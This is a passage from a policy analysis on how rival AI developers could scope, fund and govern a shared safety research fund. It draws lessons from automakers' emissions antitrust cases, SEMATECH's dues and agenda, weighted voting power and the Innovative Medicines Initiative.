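By the early 1950s, it was clear that cars were a major source of Los Angeles smog, and California officials pressed the manufacturers to do something about it. The companies set up a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents without royalties. They later defended themselves jointly in General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), arguing that there was no ordinary competition for them to suppress. They said a pollution device made a car more expensive and affected its engine without making it easier to sell. By that reasoning, pollution control was an ideal subject for precompetitive research.

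The agreement covered more than patents. Judge Manuel Real of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the companies had agreed to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. They had also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented, so any one company could block either.

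In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders. The fullest surviving version of the allegations used here is a later complaint by fifteen states, State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which the companies said largely repeated the wording of earlier suits based on the government's. The states alleged that the companies had agreed:

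- to treat all their work on pollution control as non-competitive
- to install new equipment only on a common date, and on at least three occasions to try to delay it
- to appraise outsiders' patents jointly, and to insist that any licence offered to one company be on terms as good for the others
- to restrict publicity about their research

The states alleged, among other delays, that the companies held back a device that returned crankcase fumes to the engine. According to the states, the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but in 1961 they agreed to wait until 1963 everywhere except California. The states also accused them of delaying an improvement that California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

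If the allegations were true, the companies had a clear motive to do less together than any of them might have done alone. A company that fitted a working device would have shown regulators that every company could fit one, which would have imposed costs on its rivals. An AI developer that showed how to block the chatbot trick cheaply could put its rivals in the same position.

No court decided whether the companies had delayed anything. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting liability. They said the suit had forced them to settle because their engineers could have faced criminal claims for continuing to cooperate. They also pointed out that they had voluntarily fitted crankcase controls to 1961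 models in California, two model years before the state required them.

The settlement, a consent decree, stopped the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, but it did not compensate anyone for dirty air. States and cities asked the court to make the companies fit controls to older cars at their own expense. Judge Real assumed that there had been some agreement to delay but still dismissed the claims, reasoning that antitrust law protects competition and that the plaintiffs were complaining about a public nuisance. He also considered the agreement to share patents lawful in itself. Outsiders who suspect that an AI fund has neglected a hazard therefore cannot count on antitrust law to correct it.

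In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed to let the decree's restrictions lapse, but the court set the agreement aside because they had skipped the legally required public procedure. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) followed and ran for five years. It drew a distinction worth copying, allowing otherwise lawful joint research but prohibiting the companies from agreeing to delay installing a device, to restrain one another's decisions about installation dates, or to refrain from making individual statements to regulators. If they agreed to restrict publicity about research, they had to give the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

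### The diesel cartel

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. In July 2021, the European Commission decided that they had broken competition law between 2009 and 2014 by coordinating the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and by exchanging their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. A bigger tank lets a car use more fluid, and so clean more of its exhaust, between refills. The coordination removed much of the companies' uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust better than the law required.

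EUbusiness reports in *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) that the fines came to €875,189,000 and that Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. DieselNet reported that this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. BMW Group states in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it always built its tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. If so, a firm can be fined for taking part in such talks even if it later does better than the agreed figure.

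On the same day, the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other areas of cooperation that it saw no reason to take action against. The letter, in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives the department's views rather than a formal decision, but its reasons are unusually helpful for drafting a scope clause. The table lists six of the eight areas, with possible counterparts in an AI safety fund.

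| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set up the software for its own cars | Shared testing software that each firm adapts to its own models |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each stayed free to develop and sell other technology | Funding one kind of defence while firms remain free to pursue others |
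| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and cleaning did not seem to suffer | A common format for reporting weaknesses |
| Drew up minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | A minimum test that any firm may exceed |
| Discussed a network of refill stations | They shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Pooled statistics on attempted attacks |
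| Prepared a common position on future laws | They were trying to influence legislation, which must not become a cover for coordinating in the market | Joint comments on a proposed AI law |

Most of these reasons depend on each company's freedom to do more or do something different. So AI developers can fairly safely study a weakness together and publish what they learn, but it would be much riskier for them to agree on how well their chatbots should resist attacks that exploit it, or on when to release a fix.

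Unfortunately, a narrow scope is also fairly safe under competition law. By the department's reasoning on liquid systems, the developers could probably leave the trick out of their fund as long as each remained free to study it alone. The law can stop them from agreeing not to study a question, but it does not require them to fund research on it.

### The law a shared AI fund faces

US antitrust law gives joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. The Act also spares firms triple damages if they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing. The government then publishes a notice naming the members and describing the venture's objectives, which gives outsiders at least a rough idea of its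 scope.

The Act does not normally protect an agreement that stops members from doing other research, unless they need the restriction to prevent someone from misappropriating what they have shared or discovered together. AI developers could therefore fund a study of the chatbot trick under the Act, but it would not protect a promise to study the trick only through the fund.

The semiconductor industry shows how much cooperation the Act can shelter. Chipmakers and their suppliers drew up a shared roadmap that coordinated when new manufacturing technology would arrive, which antitrust officials would normally view with suspicion. Flamm credits the Act's limited immunity with letting the roadmap flourish. The chipmakers coordinated timing to move faster, and their rivals had a strong incentive to keep up, whereas the carmakers allegedly coordinated timing to slow down.

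Firms have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Those guidelines offered research ventures a safety zone if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained outside the venture. A fund that included most of the leading AI developers might have struggled to qualify, but its lawyers would have had a standard to work with. The withdrawal did not affect the 1984 Act. A fund that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

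European Union rules that took effect in 2023 automatically exempt many joint research agreements between rivals, but only if the rivals' combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that in some markets, and would then have to show that their arrangement was justified. An agreement also loses the exemption if it prevents members from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends.

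Firms can face an antitrust investigation even when they agree to do more for the public. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers over agreements with California on greenhouse gas emissions. It closed the investigation the following year without bringing a case, but the investigation probably made company lawyers more cautious. A developer that wants the chatbot study dropped can say its lawyers are worried, and the fund's staff would struggle to tell whether the worry was sincere. The fund should therefore have its own competition lawyer, so that it doesn't have to rely on a member's lawyer to judge which questions are too risky.

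### Writing the scope clause

**Precompetitive safety research** is the easiest wording to sign, but the term has no agreed meaning, so a firm can use it to keep the chatbot study out. The wording is acceptable if the alternative is no fund, or if someone outside the firms has the final say on what it means.

The founders can agree on a list of topics for the fund to study. Lawyers and applicants like lists because they make clear what is allowed, and a list simplifies the notice to the government. But the founders write the list when they know least about future hazards. If a new kind of attack appears a year later, the fund can't study it until the members agree to change the list, which gives a reluctant firm an easy way to delay. A list suits a small fund that will spend its money within a year or two.

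One test puts a question in scope if there is some evidence that the weakness it concerns affects the products of at least two members. This suits joint funding because results about a common weakness are useful to everyone and hard for one firm to keep to itself. A firm would also find it difficult to call such a question a private commercial matter. However, the test leaves out flaws in a single firm's model, which may be just as dangerous. Someone also has to look for the weakness in several models before knowing whether a study qualifies, so the fund would need to be able to pay for small pilot tests.

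The clause might name a hazard and list specific exclusions. For example, it could cover any research on how people can misuse the members' models, except research that would reveal prices, customers, release dates or the design of unreleased products. A firm that objected to the chatbot study would have to show which exclusion covered it. Firms will find this harder to accept, and they will probably argue for more exclusions, including some broad enough to rule out the whole subject. But the negotiation at least forces them to name what they want to keep out while outsiders can still object.

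The hazard clause is the best of these for a lasting safety fund, and the shared-weakness test can settle disputes. If a firm claims that an exclusion covers a question, but the weakness it concerns has also turned up in a rival's model, the question should stay on the shared agenda.

Whichever wording the firms choose, the car cases suggest that the agreement should state some freedoms explicitly. Each member should be free to study any question on its own and publish its own results, to fix its product sooner or better than the others, and to speak to regulators separately. These freedoms reduce the legal risk and let any member study a question it thinks matters, even if the fund leaves it out.

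## Setting each firm's share of the cost

The way rival firms split the cost of a joint fund affects its research agenda, because the split determines which firms can afford to join, how much money the fund would lose if a member left, and what conditions a large funder can attach to its contribution.

SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, is the best-documented example. The Defense Department helped pay for its first eight years, so the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reported on it repeatedly. The members wanted to catch up with Japanese manufacturers, who had taken much of their market.

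### What each chipmaker paid

In 1987 the chipmakers' trade association suggested that each member contribute 1% of its annual sales. Tech Monitor reported that the association was thinking of 20 to 30 members, who would raise $125 million a year if the government matched it. Fourteen companies joined, and the budget came to about $200 million a year, half of it public money.

According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, a history of the consortium, the members first approved a formula under which each paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the members' combined contribution. That contribution was about $100 million a year, so the maximum was about $15 million. SEMATECH does not seem to have published its dues, but GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) gives the same range. Some members made computers and bought many of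 their chips. SEMATECH could charge such companies on the value of the chips they bought, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989).

The table works out the dues for three imaginary members.

| Member | Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales | Share of members' $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $40 million | $0.4 million | $1 million | 2.5% | 1% |
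| Middling | $600 million | $6 million | $6 million | 1% | 6% |
| Very large | $4 billion | $40 million | $15 million | 0.375% | 15% |

The minimum raised the dues of companies with chip sales below $100 million, and the ceiling lowered them for companies with sales above $1.5 billion. Relative to its sales, the small company in the table paid more than six times as much as the very large one. SEMATECH told GAO that the arrangement was fair to small members because every member had one vote, the dues stopped large members from dominating, and everyone had equal access to the technology. For its $1 million, a small member did get the same vote as IBM and access to $200 million of research a year.

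By law, government money could not exceed half the cost of SEMATECH's research. By the end of 1991, members had contributed $406.8 million by the official count and governments had contributed $402.2 million. Because government funding was already so close to the limit, losing a member that paid $15 million a year could have cut research by $30 million a year unless the others made up the difference. Ten of the twelve companies still in the consortium in 1992 indicated to GAO that they were unwilling to pay more. Matching therefore doubled the amount of research that depended on each member's dues, which strengthened every member's threat to leave. The founding agreement reduced this risk by committing members to full funding for the first four years and requiring two years' notice before they left.

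### Equal votes and unequal staff

Each member had one seat on the board, however much it paid. The equipment and materials suppliers shared another seat through their association, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended without a vote.

A member's financial contribution to SEMATECH generally determined how many engineers and managers it could send to work there, usually for two years. In September 1989, each company had between 3 and 27 of these assignees at SEMATECH. They held 51% of the posts in the operating divisions, and by 1991 assignees made up nearly 60% of the technical staff.

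People in those posts helped set the agenda, because the staff drew up the budget. In 1991, the managers of each research area proposed projects based on what they knew and what suppliers and experts told them. The proposals came to more than $200 million a year, so the chief executive's office imposed a $200 million limit and the managers revised their plans to fit it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had the formal authority and these managers had much of the real authority. GAO reported no case of a large member using its people to steer money towards its own interests, but a company with 27 people inside SEMATECH would have heard about a proposal sooner than a company with three.

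SEMATECH also agreed not to hire assignees permanently without their employer's consent. Members would otherwise have been reluctant to lend their best people. It also meant that the assignees' next job depended on the company that had lent them, and 13 of the 19 former assignees whom GAO interviewed considered the posting valuable for their careers there. An AI safety fund that copied this arrangement could give five firms equal votes while one firm had nine times as many people working at the fund as another. An employee of the largest developer might well be the first to read a proposal for the chatbot study.

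Congress also wanted outsiders to have a say, so in December 1987 it created a council of officials and business leaders to advise SEMATECH on its goals. Almost two years later the council had never met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President the names of its seven industry members. This is a precedent for the Frontier Model Forum's missing advisory board, although the law required SEMATECH's council.

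### From a factory to the suppliers

Executives from several member companies and their suppliers drew up the first research plan in 1987. The plan put more than 80% of the budget into SEMATECH's own operations, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Under the plan, the consortium would build a chip factory, use it to demonstrate better manufacturing methods, and work there with selected American equipment makers.

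DARPA forced the first change. It took over the government's side of the project in April 1988 and found the plan inadequate. It would not sign the agreement releasing the federal money until SEMATECH promised a detailed operating plan and committed at least 20% of the budget to research by outside equipment makers, universities and federal laboratories. The board accepted these terms in April, and DARPA signed in May. DARPA had no vote, and Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to alter the research programme, but DARPA had influence because it had not yet paid.

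SEMATECH's chief administrative officer later told GAO that DARPA had neither micromanaged the consortium nor pushed it towards defence research. But *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for the advisory council that had not met, described early tensions between SEMATECH and DARPA over planning, leadership and flexible production. During 1988 SEMATECH broadened its plans from standard memory chips to include flexible manufacturing of specialised ones. DARPA probably had some part in this change as well, because the armed forces buy chips in small batches and it wanted factories that could make these cheaply.

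SEMATECH's managers and members made the next change themselves. Early in 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy more than 60% of the equipment for their advanced factories from Japanese suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that American suppliers would not survive without a major effort. It gave them higher priority, reduced its work on manufacturing methods, and stopped working on the testing and packaging of finished chips. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers.

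The study was probably not the only cause of the turn to suppliers. Mayer reported that SEMATECH had already scheduled 40% of its 1989 spending for off-site research, twice DARPA's minimum. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes the turn mainly to members' reluctance to share the manufacturing processes on which they competed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, also pointed to members' different reasons for joining in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003). He recalled that some expected to receive the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing, and that SEMATECH could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

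These explanations are compatible. The equipment study gave SEMATECH a good reason to help suppliers, and the members' secrecy had made the factory less useful. For example, AT&T had lent SEMATECH the design and process for a memory chip, but the other members could not have the details of the process because AT&T considered it proprietary. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the other members would therefore not have benefited from further improvements in producing that chip.

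An AI safety fund could drift in the same way. If its members would not share enough detail about their models for useful tests, it might drop the planned chatbot study and move on to hardware security or shared evaluation software.

Changing course was expensive because SEMATECH had already spent heavily on its first plan. In 1988 and 1989 it spent $177 million on buildings, almost as much as the $183 million that members had paid in dues by then. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of the factory's capacity. It had also ordered specialised machines for work that it cut back in 1989, and could not cancel all the orders. It paid $1.5 million for one machine, leased it to IBM for $510,000 and then sold it to IBM for $100,000. A fund that gives grants can change its plans at lower cost than one that starts by building a laboratory.

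DARPA proposed another change in 1992. Its general grant left the agenda mostly to SEMATECH. From 1994, DARPA wanted to pay instead for the individual projects, at SEMATECH or elsewhere, that best served defence needs. SEMATECH officials objected that this would move research from technology usable in two or three years to work that would take ten years to apply. The board then voted in July 1994 to go on without federal funding, according to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the consortium's own history. Moore said the decision surprised Washington, where programmes "seem to have a life of their own". The subsidy ended in 1996.

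### Who lost out

Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected when they joined. Both had been more interested in the original plan, which was to improve yields (the proportion of chips that work) and cut costs through better manufacturing methods, than in developing new equipment with suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992, and *SEMATECH Revisited* dates Harris's departure to the same year. Micron did not answer GAO's questions, and GAO recorded no reason for its departure.

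Harris and LSI Logic had the same vote as every other member, but their votes did not preserve the programme they had joined for. The Defense Department had helped to pay for a change of direction that disappointed Harris, its largest supplier of integrated circuits in 1991.

Other companies never joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said they were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. The ten had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, although five of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately. Critics pointed out that the members were among the largest American chipmakers and that SEMATECH gave many of its contracts to large suppliers.

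A company that joined late had to pay dues for every year since SEMATECH began. This stopped firms from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded, but it also raised the price of joining every year. By 1992, even a company paying the minimum dues would have owed several million dollars. The board agreed in principle to drop the rule after that year, though it had no serious applicant at the time. According to Moore, essentially no new American companies ever joined, which he counted among SEMATECH's disappointments.

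SEMATECH also tried to reward members for paying. Its early contracts gave them the exclusive right to buy new equipment for a year. The suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive, so in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive the equipment first. An AI safety fund could hardly offer even early access, since a defence against a trick used on chatbots does the most good if every developer adopts it at once. A paying firm is therefore more likely to ask for a say in the research agenda.

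GAO nevertheless considered industry leadership one of SEMATECH's main strengths. It concluded that companies should lead such a consortium because they can best assess their own manufacturing weaknesses, and it praised senior executives for setting priorities and following up on late projects. In the same report, it criticised the executives' first plan for promising too much and paying too little attention to how fast American suppliers were losing customers. DARPA insisted on outside work in 1988, and the members chose the same direction themselves a year later.

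GAO's praise seems fair for chips, since a chipmaker with poor yields loses money until it finds and fixes the cause. AI developers have less reason to put their weaknesses on a shared agenda, so GAO's conclusion gives little support to letting them run a safety fund alone.

### What the economists measured

Irwin and Klenow found that members cut their research spending, which looked like evidence that the consortium replaced private work. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 companies between 1971 and 1993. They estimated the cut at about 1% of sales when they weighted all companies equally and about 1.5% when they gave larger companies more weight.

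In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the calculation with the original data. They got the same 1.5% when they weighted larger companies more heavily, but practically nothing when they weighted all companies equally. Only six of the 71 companies had been SEMATECH members, and twelve were not directly involved in making chips. With 46 more companies and five more years of data, the estimates became less precise and changed a lot depending on which companies were included. Flamm and Wang still thought that members had probably cut their spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the model.

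Even if research spending did fall, the cut might have been harmless. Suppose fourteen companies each planned to spend $1 million on the same experiment, and the consortium ran it once for all of them. Spending would fall by $13 million, and each company would learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow argued that such savings don't justify a public subsidy, because companies can profit from them without one.

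Flamm and Wang replied that joint work can also lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. In a numerical version of their example, two companies would each have to spend $90 million on preliminary research and then $40 million on a product that would earn $120 million. Each would lose $10 million alone, so neither would start. If they shared the preliminary research, each would spend $85 million in all and make $35 million. Industry spending would rise from nothing to $170 million. Shared tools for testing AI models might similarly make safety work worthwhile for a small developer that could not have afforded it alone.

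Company accounts don't reliably show which of these happened. SEMATECH's members counted their dues as part of their own research spending, so any fall in the reported figure understates the fall in in-house work. The founders of a safety fund could get better evidence by asking each firm to report its in-house safety spending separately from its dues for a few years before and after it joins.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996) studied whether SEMATECH's research had paid off for its members by calculating the rate of return on a sample of projects finished by April 1993. Members had not kept consistent records of their gains, so the study relied on the companies' own estimates and counted a benefit as zero if a company would not estimate it. The economists therefore thought their figures were probably too low. They did not estimate what the projects were worth to anyone outside the consortium.

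The companies' own assessments were mixed. Of the thirteen that answered GAO in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even and two more said they had reached that point for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and three gave no overall answer. Horrigan's study of share prices suggests that benefits were uneven even among the members that stayed. SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel.

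Flamm and Wang found the best evidence of SEMATECH's value in the fact that members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. This is convincing for the companies that stayed, but the dissatisfied ones had already left. It also doesn't show the value of the research questions that SEMATECH dropped. The manufacturing research that Harris and LSI Logic wanted might have been more or less valuable than the work with suppliers, and a study of completed projects could not show which.

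### Dividing the bill for a shared AI fund

The table shows what each of five AI developers would pay under four formulas if together they raised $50 million a year for safety research. The firms and their figures are made up.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of the five firms' computing power | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | By revenue, with a 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
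| A | $40 billion | 15% | $10 million | $20 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| B | $30 billion | 35% | $10 million | $15 million | $17.5 million | $15 million |
| C | $20 billion | 25% | $10 million | $10 million | $12.5 million | $13.3 million |
| D | $8 billion | 15% | $10 million | $4 million | $7.5 million | $5.3 million |
| E | $2 billion | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1.3 million |

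**Equal shares** are simple and don't require any firm to reveal its accounts. They also make each firm's threat to leave equally strong. But firm E would pay 0.5% of its revenue and firm A only 0.025%, so E may refuse to join unless the fund is small. The chipmakers' later project on larger silicon wafers, the International 300mm Initiative, cost about $2 million per member for its first 18 months. Ham and colleagues report that early plans allowed for up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members chose a cheaper option. Equal shares suit a pilot fund, or one whose members are about the same size.

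**Shares based on revenue** are easier on small firms, but the founders have to agree on what counts as AI revenue. A company that sells access to its model can produce a figure fairly easily, but one that builds its model into a search engine or an office program can argue that it earns almost nothing from AI. SEMATECH had a similar problem with companies that used chips in their own products, and dealt with it by charging them based on their purchases.

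**Computing power** could be the basis for AI firms' shares, since training and running a large model takes a lot of it, however the firm makes its money. In the table, firm B pays the most under this formula, although firm A earns more. Firms may treat their computing figures as secret, so an independent accountant would have to check them and disclose only the resulting shares. A fund could also follow SEMATECH more closely by charging firms based on revenue, and using computing power for those whose AI revenue is hard to separate.

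Some funds avoid exact figures by sorting members into bands. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024), the price list for an American semiconductor research centre, based fees on the total revenue of a member's ultimate parent company. The fee was $2,000 for companies below $10 million and between $150,000 and $450,000 for those above $50 billion. Using the parent's revenue avoids arguments over what counts as AI, but a conglomerate with a small AI laboratory would pay more than a specialist with a large one. The $2,000 fee also makes membership affordable for the kind of company that SEMATECH's minimum excluded.

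A cap on each firm's share limits how much the fund depends on its largest payer, but the fewer the members, the higher the cap must be. SEMATECH's 15% ceiling worked with fourteen members. Five members paying at most 15% each could raise only 75% of the budget. A 20% cap would make all five pay equal shares, so a five-firm fund that wants to charge by size needs a higher cap. A cap also shifts costs to the other members. In the table, the 30% cap saves firm A $5 million, while C, D and E each pay a third more.

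**Public matching** would halve each firm's contribution and reduce the largest firm's funding share from 30% to 15%. Whether it also weakens that firm's threat to leave depends on the terms. If the government matches each private dollar, as it did for SEMATECH, firm A's departure removes its $7.5 million and another $7.5 million of public money, so the fund still loses 30% of its budget. If the government instead promises a fixed $25 million a year, the fund loses only 15%. Firms might give less once public money was certain, so the government could require them to commit a minimum amount before it signs, then keep its own contribution fixed for the whole term.

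Whichever formula the founders choose, the fund should publish what each firm pays. The later, international version of SEMATECH kept its dues secret, and Semiconductor Digest could only estimate them by dividing the budget of about $80 million among 15 members. The resulting average, a little over $5 million, doesn't show whether one company paid three times as much. Outsiders need the individual figures to judge how much a particular firm's departure would hurt the fund.

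For five developers of very different sizes, the best combination is probably shares based on revenue with computing power as the alternative measure, a cap of about 30%, a fixed public contribution, and a nominal fee for small developers. Neither staff places nor access to results should depend on payments.

A public or charitable funder should also reserve part of the budget, as DARPA did. DARPA's condition was about where the research took place, which would not be enough here, because outside researchers can also study topics the firms are comfortable with. An AI fund could instead reserve 20% for questions that outsiders propose and no member has nominated, and let people from outside the firms choose among them. The chatbot study could then be funded even if all five firms preferred to avoid it. The funder should get this in writing before it pays anything, because withholding money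 after the fund has hired staff and announced its first grants would damage the research the funder wants to support.

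## Allocating votes and vetoes

A firm's share of the costs need not determine its share of the votes. SEMATECH gave every member one seat regardless of its dues, but the firms that pay most will often ask for votes in proportion to their contributions. Proportional voting can leave one firm with no influence and let another block anything it dislikes.

### Money, votes and power

Suppose four AI developers, W, X, Y and Z, pay 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a fund's budget and hold votes in the same proportions. A topic passes if it gets more than 50% of the votes.

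The Banzhaf index measures how often each member's vote decides the result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting. To calculate it:

1. List every combination of members whose votes together would pass a proposal.
2. In each combination, mark every member who could defeat the proposal by switching to no.
3. Divide each member's marks by the total number of marks.

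| Firms voting yes | Share of votes | Firms that could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| W, X | 70% | W, X |
| W, Y | 60% | W, Y |
| W, X, Y | 90% | W |
| W, X, Z | 80% | W, X |
| W, Y, Z | 70% | W, Y |
| X, Y, Z | 60% | X, Y, Z |
| All four | 100% | None |

W has five of the twelve marks, X and Y have three each, and Z has one, so their power is 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. If the fund spends $50 million a year, X pays $5 million more than Y for the same influence.

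If a topic needs 75% of the votes, only three combinations of firms can pass it: W, X and Y; W, X and Z; and all four. W and X are essential to all three, so each has a veto, while Y and Z are each essential to only one. Voting power becomes 3/8 each for W and X and 1/8 each for Y and Z. In general, a firm can block a proposal alone if the other firms' combined votes fall short of the threshold. With a 75% threshold, any firm with more than 25% of the votes can do this. These four firms could avoid vetoes only by setting the threshold at 60% or lower.

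The five developers in the earlier comparison of cost formulas would fare worse. With revenue-based payments and a 30% cap, A and B each pay 30%, C pays about 27%, D about 11% and E about 3%. If votes followed payments, any two of A, B and C would have a majority, and no one of them could reach a majority with just D and E. The votes of D and E would therefore never change a result, even though D would pay $5.3 million a year. Raising the threshold to 75% would give A, B and C a veto each, but D and E would still have no influence on the result. Banzhaf found the same problem on the board that governed Nassau County, New York, where weighted votes left three of the six members powerless.

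The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is reasonable before anyone knows how members will vote, but it does not account for alliances. If X and Y always voted together in the four-firm fund under the simple majority rule, they would hold 50% between them, and nothing could pass without them. Their joint power would be 3/5, and W, the largest funder, would drop to 1/5, the same as Z. AI developers have ties that could produce such a bloc, since Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Founders should recalculate the index with investors and the companies they back counted as one member.

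### How vetoes narrow the agenda

Suppose each of the four firms accepts any given topic with probability 0.8, and each decides independently. The chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that at least three accept is

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ ≈ 82%.

Giving each of the four firms a veto would reject half the topics that would pass if three firms could outvote the fourth. If the same firms' votes were weighted by payment, 87% of topics would pass under a simple majority and 61% under the 75% rule. Unanimity becomes more restrictive as a fund grows, and with six members only 26% of topics would pass.

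But firms don't judge topics independently, because a flaw in one firm's model worries only that firm, while a flaw found in all their models worries every firm. The table keeps each firm's acceptance rate at 80% and varies only how their objections overlap.

| How the objections overlap | Topics that pass if three of four must agree | Topics that pass if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm objects independently | 82% | 41% |
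| No two firms object to the same topic | 100% | 20% |
| All four object to the same fifth of topics | 80% | 80% |

If each of the four firms objects to a fifth of the topics and their objections never overlap, individual vetoes can block four fifths of the topics, and abolishing vetoes would allow all of them. If all four firms object to the same topics, that fifth is blocked with or without vetoes, and it is the research an outsider would most want to see. The chatbot study belongs in that fifth. Founders who abolish vetoes will protect studies of one firm's faults, but they still need someone outside the firms to get studies of shared faults onto the agenda.

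The calculation also takes the list of topics as given, although staff may already have left some off. Firms that meet every quarter can trade votes, with one dropping its objection to a topic in return for another's support. This can save some topics that a strict count of vetoes would rule out, but no firm is likely to trade for a study that every firm dislikes.

### Who writes the proposal

Whoever drafts a proposal has power that vote counts don't measure. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model this power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. One official proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fixed level.

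Suppose the deciding voter on a fund's board wants to spend $6 million a year on attacks against the firms' own models, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the board rejects a proposed budget, last year's $2 million continues. Staff who want as much of this research as possible can propose just under $10 million and win, because that is slightly closer to $6 million than $2 million is. If last year's figure had been $5 million, they could have got no more than about $7 million. A proposer gains most when rejection would leave the deciding voter with something they like much less.

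Staff who want less of this research can leave it off the agenda. Spending then stays at $2 million, although the board would have approved three times as much. For a new topic the fallback is usually no funding, so a drafter who dislikes the chatbot study can block it by not proposing it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board loses control because it lacks information. Here the board knows what it wants but loses control because it can't make its own proposals.

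A simple remedy is to let several people make proposals, including some the firms did not appoint. The board should also be able to amend a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

Between 2008 and 2020, Europe's drug companies had all of these powers at once in the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the companies' trade association, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA). IMI aimed to speed up the development of medicines, especially for needs the market had not met. *The European Innovative Medicines Initiative* (Faure, Dyląg and colleagues, 2018) gives its budget as €5.3 billion from 2008 to 2024, including the years its last projects needed to finish.

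*Council Regulation (EU) No 557/2014* (Council of the European Union, 2014) set the rules for the second phase, which began in 2014. The EU promised up to €1.638 billion, of which up to €1.425 billion was available only to match contributions from EFPIA and its companies. On the governing board, the EU held 50% of the votes as a single block, and the private side's votes depended on its contributions. If the members could not reach a consensus, a decision needed 75% of all votes, so either side could block the other. A Scientific Committee of up to 11 experts could advise the board but had no vote.

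The companies contributed mostly in kind, by lending researchers' time or opening their laboratories, and took no EU money themselves. They valued these contributions using their normal accounting methods, and each had an auditor it appointed certify the result. Firms in an AI fund may well offer computing time instead of cash. If votes are allocated by contribution and a firm can count computing time at its list price, it can get votes for less than its rivals pay.

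The most detailed criticism of IMI comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020), which the Brussels lobbying watchdog published with Global Health Advocates, a campaign group. It used IMI's official evaluations, interviews, and board minutes that it obtained through freedom of information requests. It has a strong point of view, but its account of how topics began is specific:

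- EFPIA prepared the strategic research agenda in cooperation with the European Commission, the EU's executive.
- Seven Strategic Governing Groups then developed the topics for each call for proposals. In some groups, company representatives outnumbered Commission officials or Scientific Committee members by as much as twenty to one.
- Companies could count the time their staff spent in these groups as part of their contribution.
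- A member of the Scientific Committee told the campaigners that if no company would match the funding for a project, it would not happen.

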